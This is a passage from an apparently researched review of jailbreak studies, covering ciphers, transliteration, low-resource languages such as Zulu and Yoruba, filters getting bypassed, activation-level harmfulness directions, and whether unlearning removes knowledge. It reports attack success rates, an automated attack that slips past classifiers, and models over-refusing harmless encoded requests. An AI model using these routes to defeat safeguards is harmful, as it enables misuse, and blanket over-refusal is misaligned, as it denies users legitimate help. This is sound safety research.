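Long tasks may therefore be harder to carry out under a jailbreak than single questions. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse. It worked as an agent on 30 biology tasks, searching the web and delegating parts of the work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%. On the question benchmarks, the same model had lost between 8% and 15%.

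That 40% is hard to interpret. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, which a monitor could have read. The researchers pushed it to keep working in code, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The loss might be larger if an attacker kept the whole task in code, or smaller if they adapted the jailbreak better. Losses also ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% across the nine jailbreaks, so the average describes few of them well.

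Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe. Their evidence comes from one company's models and harmless questions. The experiment assumes, without testing, that a model that can decode a harmless biology question can also decode a harmful one. That assumption seems reasonable.

### Why earlier work found no such trend

Nikolić and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that more capable models did not have a lower jailbreak tax. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and under most of their attacks the largest model lost about as much accuracy as the smallest.

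Their formula has the same form as the one above, but they counted only questions that the jailbroken model had answered. Zhu and colleagues divided by all the questions, so a refusal would count as a wrong answer. Some of the loss they measured in weaker models could therefore come from refusals of harmless questions. Their transcripts suggest that decoding is a major cause, but they don't show it is the only one.

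The attacks differ more than the formulas do. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight, and none of them was a cipher. The most damaging used a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt. Rewriting can change the question or bury it under other material, and a better model cannot recover details that the prompt no longer contains. Nikolić and colleagues also tried telling the second model to leave the question unchanged. A cipher preserves the question exactly, so a model that can undo the cipher recovers the full question. The other jailbreaks in the Anthropic study also kept the question's wording intact.

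The two studies also tested models of different ability. On the WMDP biology questions, with no jailbreak, Llama's accuracy rose from 69.5% in the smallest version to 82.8% in the largest. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2% on a similar set. The earlier comparison stops roughly where the later one starts, so the tax could stay flat among weaker models and fall among stronger ones. Running both sets of attacks on both families of models would test this, but nobody has done so.

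The two studies also differ on whether accuracy falls more on harder tasks. Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that it does. Their most damaging attacks reduced accuracy by a larger share on school mathematics than on competition problems. However, they varied difficulty within mathematics, while Zhu and colleagues compared recall with reasoning, so both findings may be right.

### Does a model refuse once it has read the request?

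A stronger model will not necessarily help with a harmful request in code, since it may read the request, see what the user wants and refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a change to refusal training for the company's reasoning models, starting with o1. The models learned the text of the safety policies and practised reasoning about them before answering. In one example, a user asks in cipher for help with hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the message in its private reasoning, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the relevant policy and declines. GPT-4 had mostly failed to follow the same cipher in 2023.

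The developer chose this single example, so it shows that a model can behave this way but not how often. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* offers some independent support for the idea behind it, reporting that ordinary refusal training carries over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of attack and that training a model to reason about safety carries over better.

Maskey and colleagues asked older models only to decrypt harmless texts and harmful instructions written in the same four simple codes. A model that decrypts the harmless texts but not the harmful ones is presumably refusing, since the codes are equally hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 71% of the harmless texts exactly and 46% of the harmful instructions. GPT-4o decrypted 48% and 42%.

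The best decoder therefore held back most, which fits the hope that understanding helps a model refuse. But GPT-4o mini also held back more than GPT-4o, a better decoder, dropping from 36% to 19%. Willingness to refuse seems to depend on how each company trained each model, not just on how well the model reads. Maskey and colleagues do not regard these refusals as clearly good, because decrypting a sentence is different from carrying out the instruction in it. They would have preferred a model that decrypts the text and then treats the contents with care.

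Models of intermediate capability can read an encoded request and answer it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of 150 harmful prompts in the standard encoding that Wei and colleagues had used. The researchers left out the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 because it could not decode the prompts. Two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family could, and 21% of one model's replies and 18% of the other's scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call the attack's effect limited because a small number of replies accounted for most of the harm.

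A harmful request can be hard to recognise even when it isn't encoded. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares requests stated outright with the same requests broken into pieces that the model had to put together. Models responded safely to 95% or more of the explicit requests, even in very long texts. When they had to infer the request, they responded safely 55% of the time with no surrounding text and 42% of the time in the longest texts. A model that replied unsafely to a scattered request had presumably worked out what the request was, so the failure is mostly in refusing rather than understanding.

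### Models that can recover the meaning and do not use it

Bin Safi found that the line between requests a model can read and requests it cannot is less clear than the discussion so far assumes. The study tested ten open-weight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 200 harmful requests. Each request appeared in three ordinary forms and three rewritten ones: Arabic in Latin letters, Hindi in Latin letters, and English with digits in place of some letters. Many people write Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters every day, so these forms are closer to unusual spelling than to secret codes.

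The models refused 93% of the requests in ordinary Arabic and 25% of those in Latin letters. Counting only refusals would make this look like a more serious jailbreak than it was, because only 5% of the replies to the requests in Latin letters were on topic and 64% were about something else. Of the 12,000 replies to requests in all forms, 1.0% contained specific and usable harmful content.

Bin Safi tested whether the models refused fewer rewritten requests because they could not read them. It showed some of the models a rewritten request with four possible meanings and recorded which meaning they gave the highest probability. The wrong options were similar requests, and the models could not refuse because they did not write a reply. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning 78.5% of the time for Arabic in Latin letters, where guessing would give 25%. When asked directly, it refused 5% of requests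 of this kind, compared with 94% in ordinary Arabic.

So the model could work out the meaning when the task required it, but mostly failed to when writing an ordinary reply. Models refused somewhat more often when they had recovered the meaning, rejecting 18% of those requests compared with 8% of the rest.

Bin Safi then had five models convert each request back to its ordinary form before responding. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting. In the best case, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters went from refusing 34% of the rewritten Hindi requests to 86%. These models still had their refusal training, but they needed readable text to apply it. The gain depended on how accurately the model converted the text. When it mistook a harmful word for an innocent one, it answered the innocent question.

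The three sizes of Gemma 3 come close to the comparison needed to test safeguards that depend on a model's ignorance, because one company trained them as one generation. The table shows the share of rewritten requests that each model refused and the share it answered on topic.

| Gemma 3 | Arabic in Latin letters: refused / on topic | Hindi in Latin letters: refused / on topic | English with digits: refused / on topic |
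|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 56% / 0% | 59% / 0% | 46% / 0% |
| 4 billion | 24% / 5% | 26% / 11% | 32% / 1% |
| 27 billion | 74% / 14% | 86% / 8% | 78% / 0% |

In all three columns the middle model refused least, but harmful answers did not peak in the middle of the capability range. For Arabic, the largest model gave the most on-topic replies, and 4.0% of its replies contained specific harmful content, the highest figure for any of the ten models in that form. It refused far more often than the middle model and also answered more often, because far fewer of its replies were off topic.

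Bin Safi suggests that stronger models, which read such text fluently, may have a different problem from small ones. Safety training in more scripts would help a model that reads the script well and still answers the request, but it does not address the cause when a small model fails to use what it could recover from the text. The study did not test any model above 27 billion parameters, so this remains a prediction.

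### When a refusal shows nothing about understanding

A high refusal rate on encoded requests can be as misleading as a low one. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They sent the requests first in plain text and then with many letters swapped for lookalike characters. With the encoded versions, they included instructions telling the models that the text was in code.

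| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% |

Llama refused 99% of both harmful and harmless encoded requests, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. Qwen kept most of its ability to tell the two apart. Judged on the harmful requests alone, all four models would look safe when requests are encoded, and Mistral would look much safer than it does in plain text.

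The researchers also put the instructions about a code around unencoded text. This wrapping accounted for the loss of discrimination on two of the four models, and the altered characters accounted for it on a third. Bin Safi sent the rewritten requests without any wrapping, which may help to explain why the models in that study mostly gave off-topic answers while these refused so much. Llama 3.1 8B, which was in both studies, refused 46% of the requests in which digits replaced letters and 99% of those in which lookalike characters did. Because the alterations also differed, this comparison is only weak evidence that the wrapping increased refusals.

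With a second encoding, Mistral could not read anything and refused every request, harmful or harmless. Its inability to read the requests worked as a safeguard in an unusual way, because the model refused what it could not understand instead of replying with nonsense. The result is safe, but counting refusals would give the false impression that the model had judged the requests to be harmful. If a later version learned to read that encoding, the old refusal rate would not predict its behaviour.

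Zhang and colleagues followed one published training recipe through three successive stages and found that more safety training helped with encoded requests about as much as with plain ones, leaving the models roughly as far behind on encoded requests as before. They measured the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which grew from 55 to 80 points for plain-text requests and from 20 to 46 points for encoded ones. Over the same stages, refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, which on its own would look like no progress or a slight decline.

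These are small models, and stronger ones could give different results. But larger studies also rarely check what a model does with a harmless request in code. The researchers read eleven papers on attacks that transform the user's text and two well-known tests of excessive refusal. The attack papers tend to concentrate on harmful requests, and the refusal tests use only plain text. Wei and colleagues did include one harmless encoded request with every attack in 2023, but Zhang and colleagues found that later papers had not kept up the practice.

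### A filter that reads less than the model it protects

A developer can also put a filter in front of the model, but Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a filter without the model's decoding ability would let encoded requests through. The filter's ignorance then works against the developer, because the model can understand the requests that the filter missed.

Maskey and colleagues later measured the effect on GPT-4o with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. When Llama Guard checked only the incoming text, GPT-4o still decrypted 41% of the encoded harmful instructions exactly, against 42% with no guard. When it checked GPT-4o's plain-text output, the figure fell to 5%, and decryption of harmless texts hardly changed. The guard did better on the output because GPT-4o had already decoded the text. It would lose that advantage if a user could get the model to reply in code as well.

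Anthropic's current filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, check the request and the reply together. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 harmful biology prompts through their jailbreaks on the three models that these filters protect, and most of the jailbreaks almost never got past them. Complex ciphers got past 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Getting past the filters does not mean that the user received anything harmful, because the filters would presumably also let through a refusal or a page of nonsense.

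One automated attack got past the filter in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. It misleads the classifier but leaves the question in plain language, so the model has nothing to decode. A model's inability to read codes therefore gives no protection against an attacker with the resources to mount this attack.

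## Do languages that a model knows poorly protect it or expose it?

A low-resource language is one with little text in a model's training data. Researchers often count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu all fall below that threshold, although each has millions of speakers.

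A model may be unable to read a request in a language it knows poorly, just as it may be unable to read one in cipher. But it usually knows something of the language. For example, it may know enough Zulu to answer a harmful request but not enough to refuse it reliably.

### More harmful answers and more irrelevant ones

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated a set of harmful English prompts into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. Its rate of harmful replies was 25% to 38% in the low-resource languages and never above 2% in the high-resource ones. Its replies were also less relevant in the low-resource languages, where it followed 65% to 82% of the prompts, compared with 98% or more in the high-resource ones.

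The researchers left irrelevant replies out of the first figure:

harmful rate = harmful replies ÷ (harmful replies + refusals)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant replies ÷ all replies)

In the product d × (1 − r) × c, d corresponds to the share of prompts the model followed, and 1 − r to the share of those that received a harmful reply. Multiplying the two gives the share of all prompts that received a harmful reply. In Kamba, a Kenyan language, GPT-4 followed 65% of the prompts and gave harmful replies to 28% of those, or 18% of all prompts. If it learnt to follow every Kamba prompt but kept refusing at the same rate, that share would rise to 28%.

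Shen and colleagues call both effects curses, which they are for a Kamba speaker with an ordinary question. But the irrelevant replies also gave some protection against misuse, and a model that understood Kamba better would lose that protection.

The best-known demonstration came a year earlier, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful instructions with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 79% of the instructions in at least one of four low-resource languages. The rate in each language ranged from 16% to 53%, compared with 1% in English. The last column below leaves out the unclear replies to show roughly how GPT-4 treated the requests it understood.

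| Language | Answered on topic | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-4 answered nearly twice as many requests in Zulu as in Hmong. It hardly refused anything in Hmong, and was relatively safe there only because two-thirds of its replies were unclear. In those replies, it often just named the language or translated the request into English. Sometimes it misread the request, for example by taking a computer script to be a stage play. Its harmful answers were also less detailed than the ones it gave in English to a popular role-play jailbreak, so poor language ability seems to have lowered c as well as d.

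In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail, a test set that several later studies have reused. It contains 315 harmful prompts in English, with human translations into nine other languages. They tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 respond both to attackers who choose a language on purpose and to people who write in their own. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) summarise the result by saying that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages.

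Shen and colleagues also looked for when in training the gap opens. Before any safety training, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave harmful replies at nearly the same rate in high-resource languages (77%) and low-resource ones (80%). Meta's safety training reduced these rates to 36% and 57%. Translating safety examples into all the languages did not close the gap, and the researchers' best attempt produced rates of 57% and 71%.

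They also trained a reward model, which scores candidate answers during safety training. In the low-resource languages, it picked the better of two answers only 49% of the time, which is about chance. A model that barely knows a language apparently learns little from safety examples in it, and Shen and colleagues trace both effects to the shortage of such text in pretraining. Their direct evidence for this explanation is thin. A version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining gave fewer harmful replies, but the rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap between them stayed the same.

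### Translation alone now mostly fails

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Translating a harmful prompt was usually no longer enough to get a harmful answer. Only DeepSeek's V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

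The sample was small because the researchers kept only the 47 prompts that had come through Google Translate unusually well, so DeepSeek's 17.4% amounts to about eight answers. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 and early 2025. Every model gave the fewest harmful answers in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. Language did clearly affect how often the models wrote nonsense.

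Attackers can also approach a forbidden subject gradually, over several messages. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 English conversations of this kind from a collection of successful jailbreaks. They sent machine translations of the messages to all seven models, then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and carry on the conversation, adapting to the model's replies.

| Language | Harmful, machine-translated messages | Harmful, native speakers |
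|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% (untranslated) | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

In the automated test, attacks worked best in English and worst in the two languages with the least text on the web. Long conversations therefore exploit a weakness that exists in English too. When refusals already fail in English, an attacker gains little by switching to a language the model knows poorly, and the model is more likely to produce nonsense.

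Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower success rates in Zulu and Xhosa to bad translation rather than stronger safeguards. They translated the prompts back into English and measured how much of the original survived. This score correlated with the success rate at between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the measure, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But the correlation cannot show whether the translation was poor or the model understood Zulu poorly, because a shortage of Zulu text would cause both.

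The human conversations are also inconclusive. Native speakers raised the success rate by 12 to 13 points in Zulu and Xhosa, but English speakers, who had no translation to improve, raised it by 15. The speakers also used only three of the seven models, which did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant in the automated test.

Translation quality seems to matter less when most of the translations are sound. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared how hard each MultiJail prompt was to refuse in English and in nine other languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap in difficulty. Native speakers who checked three of the languages found problems in 11% of the translations. A few errors changed the request completely, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car".

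If bad translation protected the models in Zulu and Xhosa, part of that protection came from flaws in the attacker's translation tools. That part would shrink as the tools improve, even if the developer never changed the model.

### Does the model fail to detect the harm, or fail to act on it?

When a model answers a request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognize that the request was harmful, or it may have recognized the harm but still not refused. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the model's internal calculations.

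*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Refusals fell much further for Qwen2.5, to 28.8% in the low-resource group, than for Gemma 2, to 70.3%.

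As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these lists over many harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is called the harmfulness direction:

harmfulness direction = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of the difference

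harmfulness score of a prompt = activations · harmfulness direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A prompt scores higher when its activations lie further towards the harmful average.

Aziz and colleagues calculated the direction from ten high-resource languages. It predicts which prompts are harmful and also affects whether the models refuse them. With the direction removed from the activations, Qwen2.5 refused almost no harmful prompts in those languages, and the other two models refused fewer than 15%.

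The same direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. In most of the languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure, called AUROC, is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

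Some invented numbers show why lower scores matter. Suppose that in English, harmless prompts score about 2 and harmful ones about 8, and the model tends to refuse anything above 5. In Swahili, harmless prompts score about 0 and harmful ones about 4. A threshold of 2 would separate the Swahili prompts, but the model still uses 5, so it answers even the harmful ones. On this account, the model's scores still distinguish harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones, but its threshold is too high for that language.

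Aziz and colleagues therefore built a small classifier from several such directions and adjusted its threshold for each language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Their program then changed the model's activations without retraining the model. It added the harmfulness direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, which made the model more likely to refuse, and removed the direction when the classifier labelled the prompt harmless.

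The score was the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. With the repair, it averaged 54.5 points in the low-resource languages, compared with about 34 for the unmodified models, which refused 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones. Two existing methods scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same examples. The repair was an improvement, but the models still failed to refuse some harmful prompts after the program had added the direction.

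Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this evidence does not show that the models represent harmfulness well in these languages. In a test of a detector for harmful prompts, the negatives are the harmless prompts it should let through. An easy negative, such as a request for a soup recipe, is nothing like a harmful prompt. A hard negative, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, looks harmful. A detector that only reacted to the word "kill" could do well with easy negatives and fail with hard ones.

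Balani and Panda trained a detector on a model's activations for English prompts and then applied it to nine other languages. They did this once with easy negatives and once with hard ones. The table gives some of the AUROC results for Qwen2.5, one of the models Aziz and colleagues had used.

| Language | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
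| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With easy negatives, the detector worked almost perfectly everywhere, as Aziz and colleagues' results would suggest. With hard negatives, it still worked well in French but performed close to chance in Amharic. A second model showed the same pattern. Balani and Panda also found that prompt length partly predicts the answer in the easy set. A classifier given only the length of each prompt scored 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the hard one.

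The experiment covers only two small models and three low-resource languages. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, so harder negatives may not explain the whole fall. At one point the paper also calls its harmful prompts safe requests, presumably by mistake.

Translation errors could be another cause, since a harmful prompt and its harmless lookalike may differ by a single word. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English to check. The Telugu and Vietnamese prompts matched the original English about equally well, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so translation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, their measure compares short strings of characters, so it could miss the loss of one decisive word.

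The two findings are compatible. In Amharic, the models' activations may distinguish dangerous requests from plainly harmless ones, but not from harmless ones that sound dangerous. If so, adjusting the threshold for Amharic would restore many refusals but also make the models refuse innocent questions. Neither paper tested Aziz and colleagues' repair on these lookalike prompts, which would show how many innocent questions it causes the models to refuse.

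The right fix depends on which problem the model has. A developer can correct a misplaced threshold with a few dozen examples, without improving the model's Amharic. Fixing a blurred signal probably requires training the model on more Amharic, which would also help it answer the harmful requests that it now fails to understand.

### What happens as a model's command of a language improves

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured understanding and harm separately. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts, many about Nigerian politics and ethnic groups, and sent them to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged a sample of 120 replies for each model in each language. The models appear below in order of how many Yoruba prompts they understood.

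| Model | Understood, Yoruba | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 0% | 11% | 34% |
| Aya 101 | 28% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 0% | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 55% | 6% | 13% |

Harmful answers in Yoruba become more common from Qwen3 to GPT-4o mini, then drop sharply with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model that refused more than a few Yoruba prompts. The product d × (1 − r) × c predicts this rise and fall when refusals develop later than comprehension. A simple correlation between understanding and harm does not capture this pattern, and Anyanwu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 for Yoruba.

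The six models come from five companies and differ in more than how well they know Yoruba, so the two Llama models make a better comparison, although they differ in version as well as size. The larger one was more dangerous in Yoruba but safer in Nigerian Pidgin, which it knew better and which shares much of its vocabulary with English. In Yoruba, it understood more than the smaller model, refused just as rarely, and gave harmful answers to 31% of the prompts instead of 11%. In Pidgin, it gave harmful answers to 31% instead of 46% and refused 36% instead of 8%.

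The comprehension scores are less reliable where a model refuses often. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only 50% of the English prompts, a lower share than in Yoruba. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators presumably counted many of these short refusals as showing no understanding. This should hardly affect the Yoruba results, because most of the models refused almost nothing there. A harmful reply also doesn't always show understanding. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to more prompts than it understood, perhaps because it sometimes repeated the prompt word for word.

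The gap that Deng and colleagues found in 2023 has often disappeared in newer models. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), Lee, Maurya and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models. On average, 24.5% of replies were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the two rates were within half a percentage point of each other.

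Some of the other models were still less safe in the low-resource languages. The gap was 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 2.8 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and still had a gap of 8.8 points, so size alone does not close it. A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe, since more than a fifth of the replies in high-resource languages were unsafe.

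Some models are now less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 61 configurations of closed models, with ten replies to each prompt, and 22 of the configurations did worst in English. Many of those 22 were the same model with different randomness settings, and 16 were versions of xAI's Grok, so they are not independent cases. Across the Grok versions, the attack succeeded in 22.0% of cases in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

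Grok apparently understood the requests in Bengali and refused more of them. A poor grasp of the language could also have produced that result, as it did for GPT-4 in Hmong, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that only 2.2% of Grok's safe replies in other languages came from failing to understand. Correcting for these replies changed the success rates by less than one point. The researchers cannot explain why Grok refused more in Bengali, but the pattern differs so much between companies that training choices are a plausible cause.

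Their repeated trials also showed that models were more likely in low-resource languages to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. Someone who keeps asking in Swahili may therefore be more likely to get an answer than the average success rate suggests.

Models can also seem safer in another language because of how testers write the prompts. Lee and colleagues' main experiment compared English with Korean, mostly using elaborate jailbreaks that experts had first written in English. Models produced less harmful content in Korean. When the researchers made the same requests directly, the difference became small for closed models, and open-weight models produced more harmful content in Korean than in English. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore probably came from jailbreaks working less well once translated.

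Language still limits what models can do on longer tasks. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents that use tools over several turns and found that languages other than English did not consistently make misuse easier. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. One apparent reason misuse can be harder in other languages is that agents use tools less well in them, so they may start on a harmful task without achieving what the user wanted. That protection should weaken as agents improve.

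Teaching a model a language can directly weaken its refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan, who fine-tuned safety-trained models on only harmless text in new or invented languages and found that the models became less safe. A developer who adds a language this way may both raise d and lower r, and would need to retest refusals.

This evidence suggests that as a model learns a language better, it tends to become more dangerous in that language at first, and then safer if its refusals carry over. Refusals do not carry over automatically. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba prompts but refused 1% of them, and nothing in the study suggests that better Yoruba alone would have changed that. Training a model to reason about its rules may help its refusals carry over to other languages, as it seems to do for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

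A model does not pass through these stages in every language at once. Llama 3.3 70B refused more than a third of the prompts in Pidgin and none in Yoruba, so a test in Pidgin alone would not have revealed the lack of refusals in Yoruba. The studies described here each cover between 3 and 23 of the several thousand languages that people speak. When a developer improves a model's grasp of a language that nobody has tested, harmful answers may increase well before anyone measures the change.

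## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only hide it?

A model's trouble with ciphers and rare languages is an accident of its training, but developers can also create ignorance deliberately, through unlearning. They change a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as how to culture a dangerous virus. The aim is to lower c in the product d × (1 − r) × c, so that a user who gets past every refusal still learns nothing useful.

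Training a new model without the unwanted material would exclude that knowledge by definition, but it costs too much to repeat for every deletion, so unlearning serves as a cheaper substitute. If unlearning removes the knowledge from the model's parameters, no jailbreak can bring it back. If the knowledge is still there and the model has only stopped using it, the protection is closer to a refusal and can fail in similar ways.

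### How a developer makes a model forget

The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set holds the material that the model should lose, and the retain set holds material that it should keep. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The weight α sets how strongly training prioritizes preserving the rest of the model. If α is too low, unlearning damages unrelated abilities, and if it is too high, the unwanted knowledge may survive. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

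Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct text, and so pushes p up. Gradient ascent uses log p as the forget loss, which pushes p down. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting p from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces it by as much as cutting p from certainty to one in a thousand. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) points out that the method has no built-in stopping point and that the damage can soon spread beyond the forget set.

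A variant called negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model becomes less likely to produce the text. In its simplest setting, it starts by pushing as hard as gradient ascent, but the push falls to 2% of that strength once the model assigns the text 1/99 of its original probability.

Another approach is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to every question in the forget set. The forget loss is −log p("I don't know"). Minimizing it lowers the probability of the old answer only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1. A token ban works in the opposite direction, since removing one option raises the probability of every alternative.

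Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations inside the model's layers. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write its two losses roughly as follows:

forget loss = squared distance between the activations on forget text and a scaled-up random list

retain loss = squared distance between the activations on retain text and the original model's activations on the same text

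RMU trains a model so that text about virology pushes the activations in one layer towards noise, leaving later layers little usable information. That layer should behave as before on other subjects.

All these methods change the parameters. Other methods leave the parameters alone and alter the input, the activations or the output each time someone uses the model. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that such methods preserve general ability but may suppress the output while leaving the knowledge intact. Methods that change the parameters may also hide knowledge without removing it.

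### Testing whether the knowledge is still there

A model that fails a quiz on the forget set may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but not use it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test designed to distinguish these two cases.

They first defined removal. Suppose a model has learnt that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer unlearns this. If the true year had been 1949, the model would have learnt 1949 instead. Full removal means that the parameters after unlearning would look the same in either case, apart from random variation. In the notation of information theory:

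I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ the trained parameters, and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack:

1. Split a set of facts at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Retrain the model on T alone.
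4. Question the model about V.

Retraining the model on T should undo any general tendency to withhold facts of this kind. If the model can then answer V as well, it must have kept that knowledge through the unlearning, because it has not been trained on those answers since.

That conclusion holds only if T and V are independent, meaning that the facts in one group can't be worked out from the facts in the other. Suppose T included the founding date of the United Nations and the fact that the WHO followed three years later, while V included the WHO's founding date. Retraining on T would then teach the model the WHO's date, and the test would count that new knowledge as recovered. Older relearning tests, which retrain a model on some of the forgotten material and measure how quickly it recovers, have the same problem when the facts overlap. They also lack a baseline for how quickly a model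 that never knew the material would learn it.

Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts with little in common, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They also used the WMDP questions on weapons-related knowledge, after removing those that relied on the same information. Most of their experiments used Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They put 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They used plain text to unlearn the facts, and multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model.

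They measured the result as follows:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learnt in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested (RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers). This figure applies to unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Lucky guesses inflate it a little. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original accuracy above chance.

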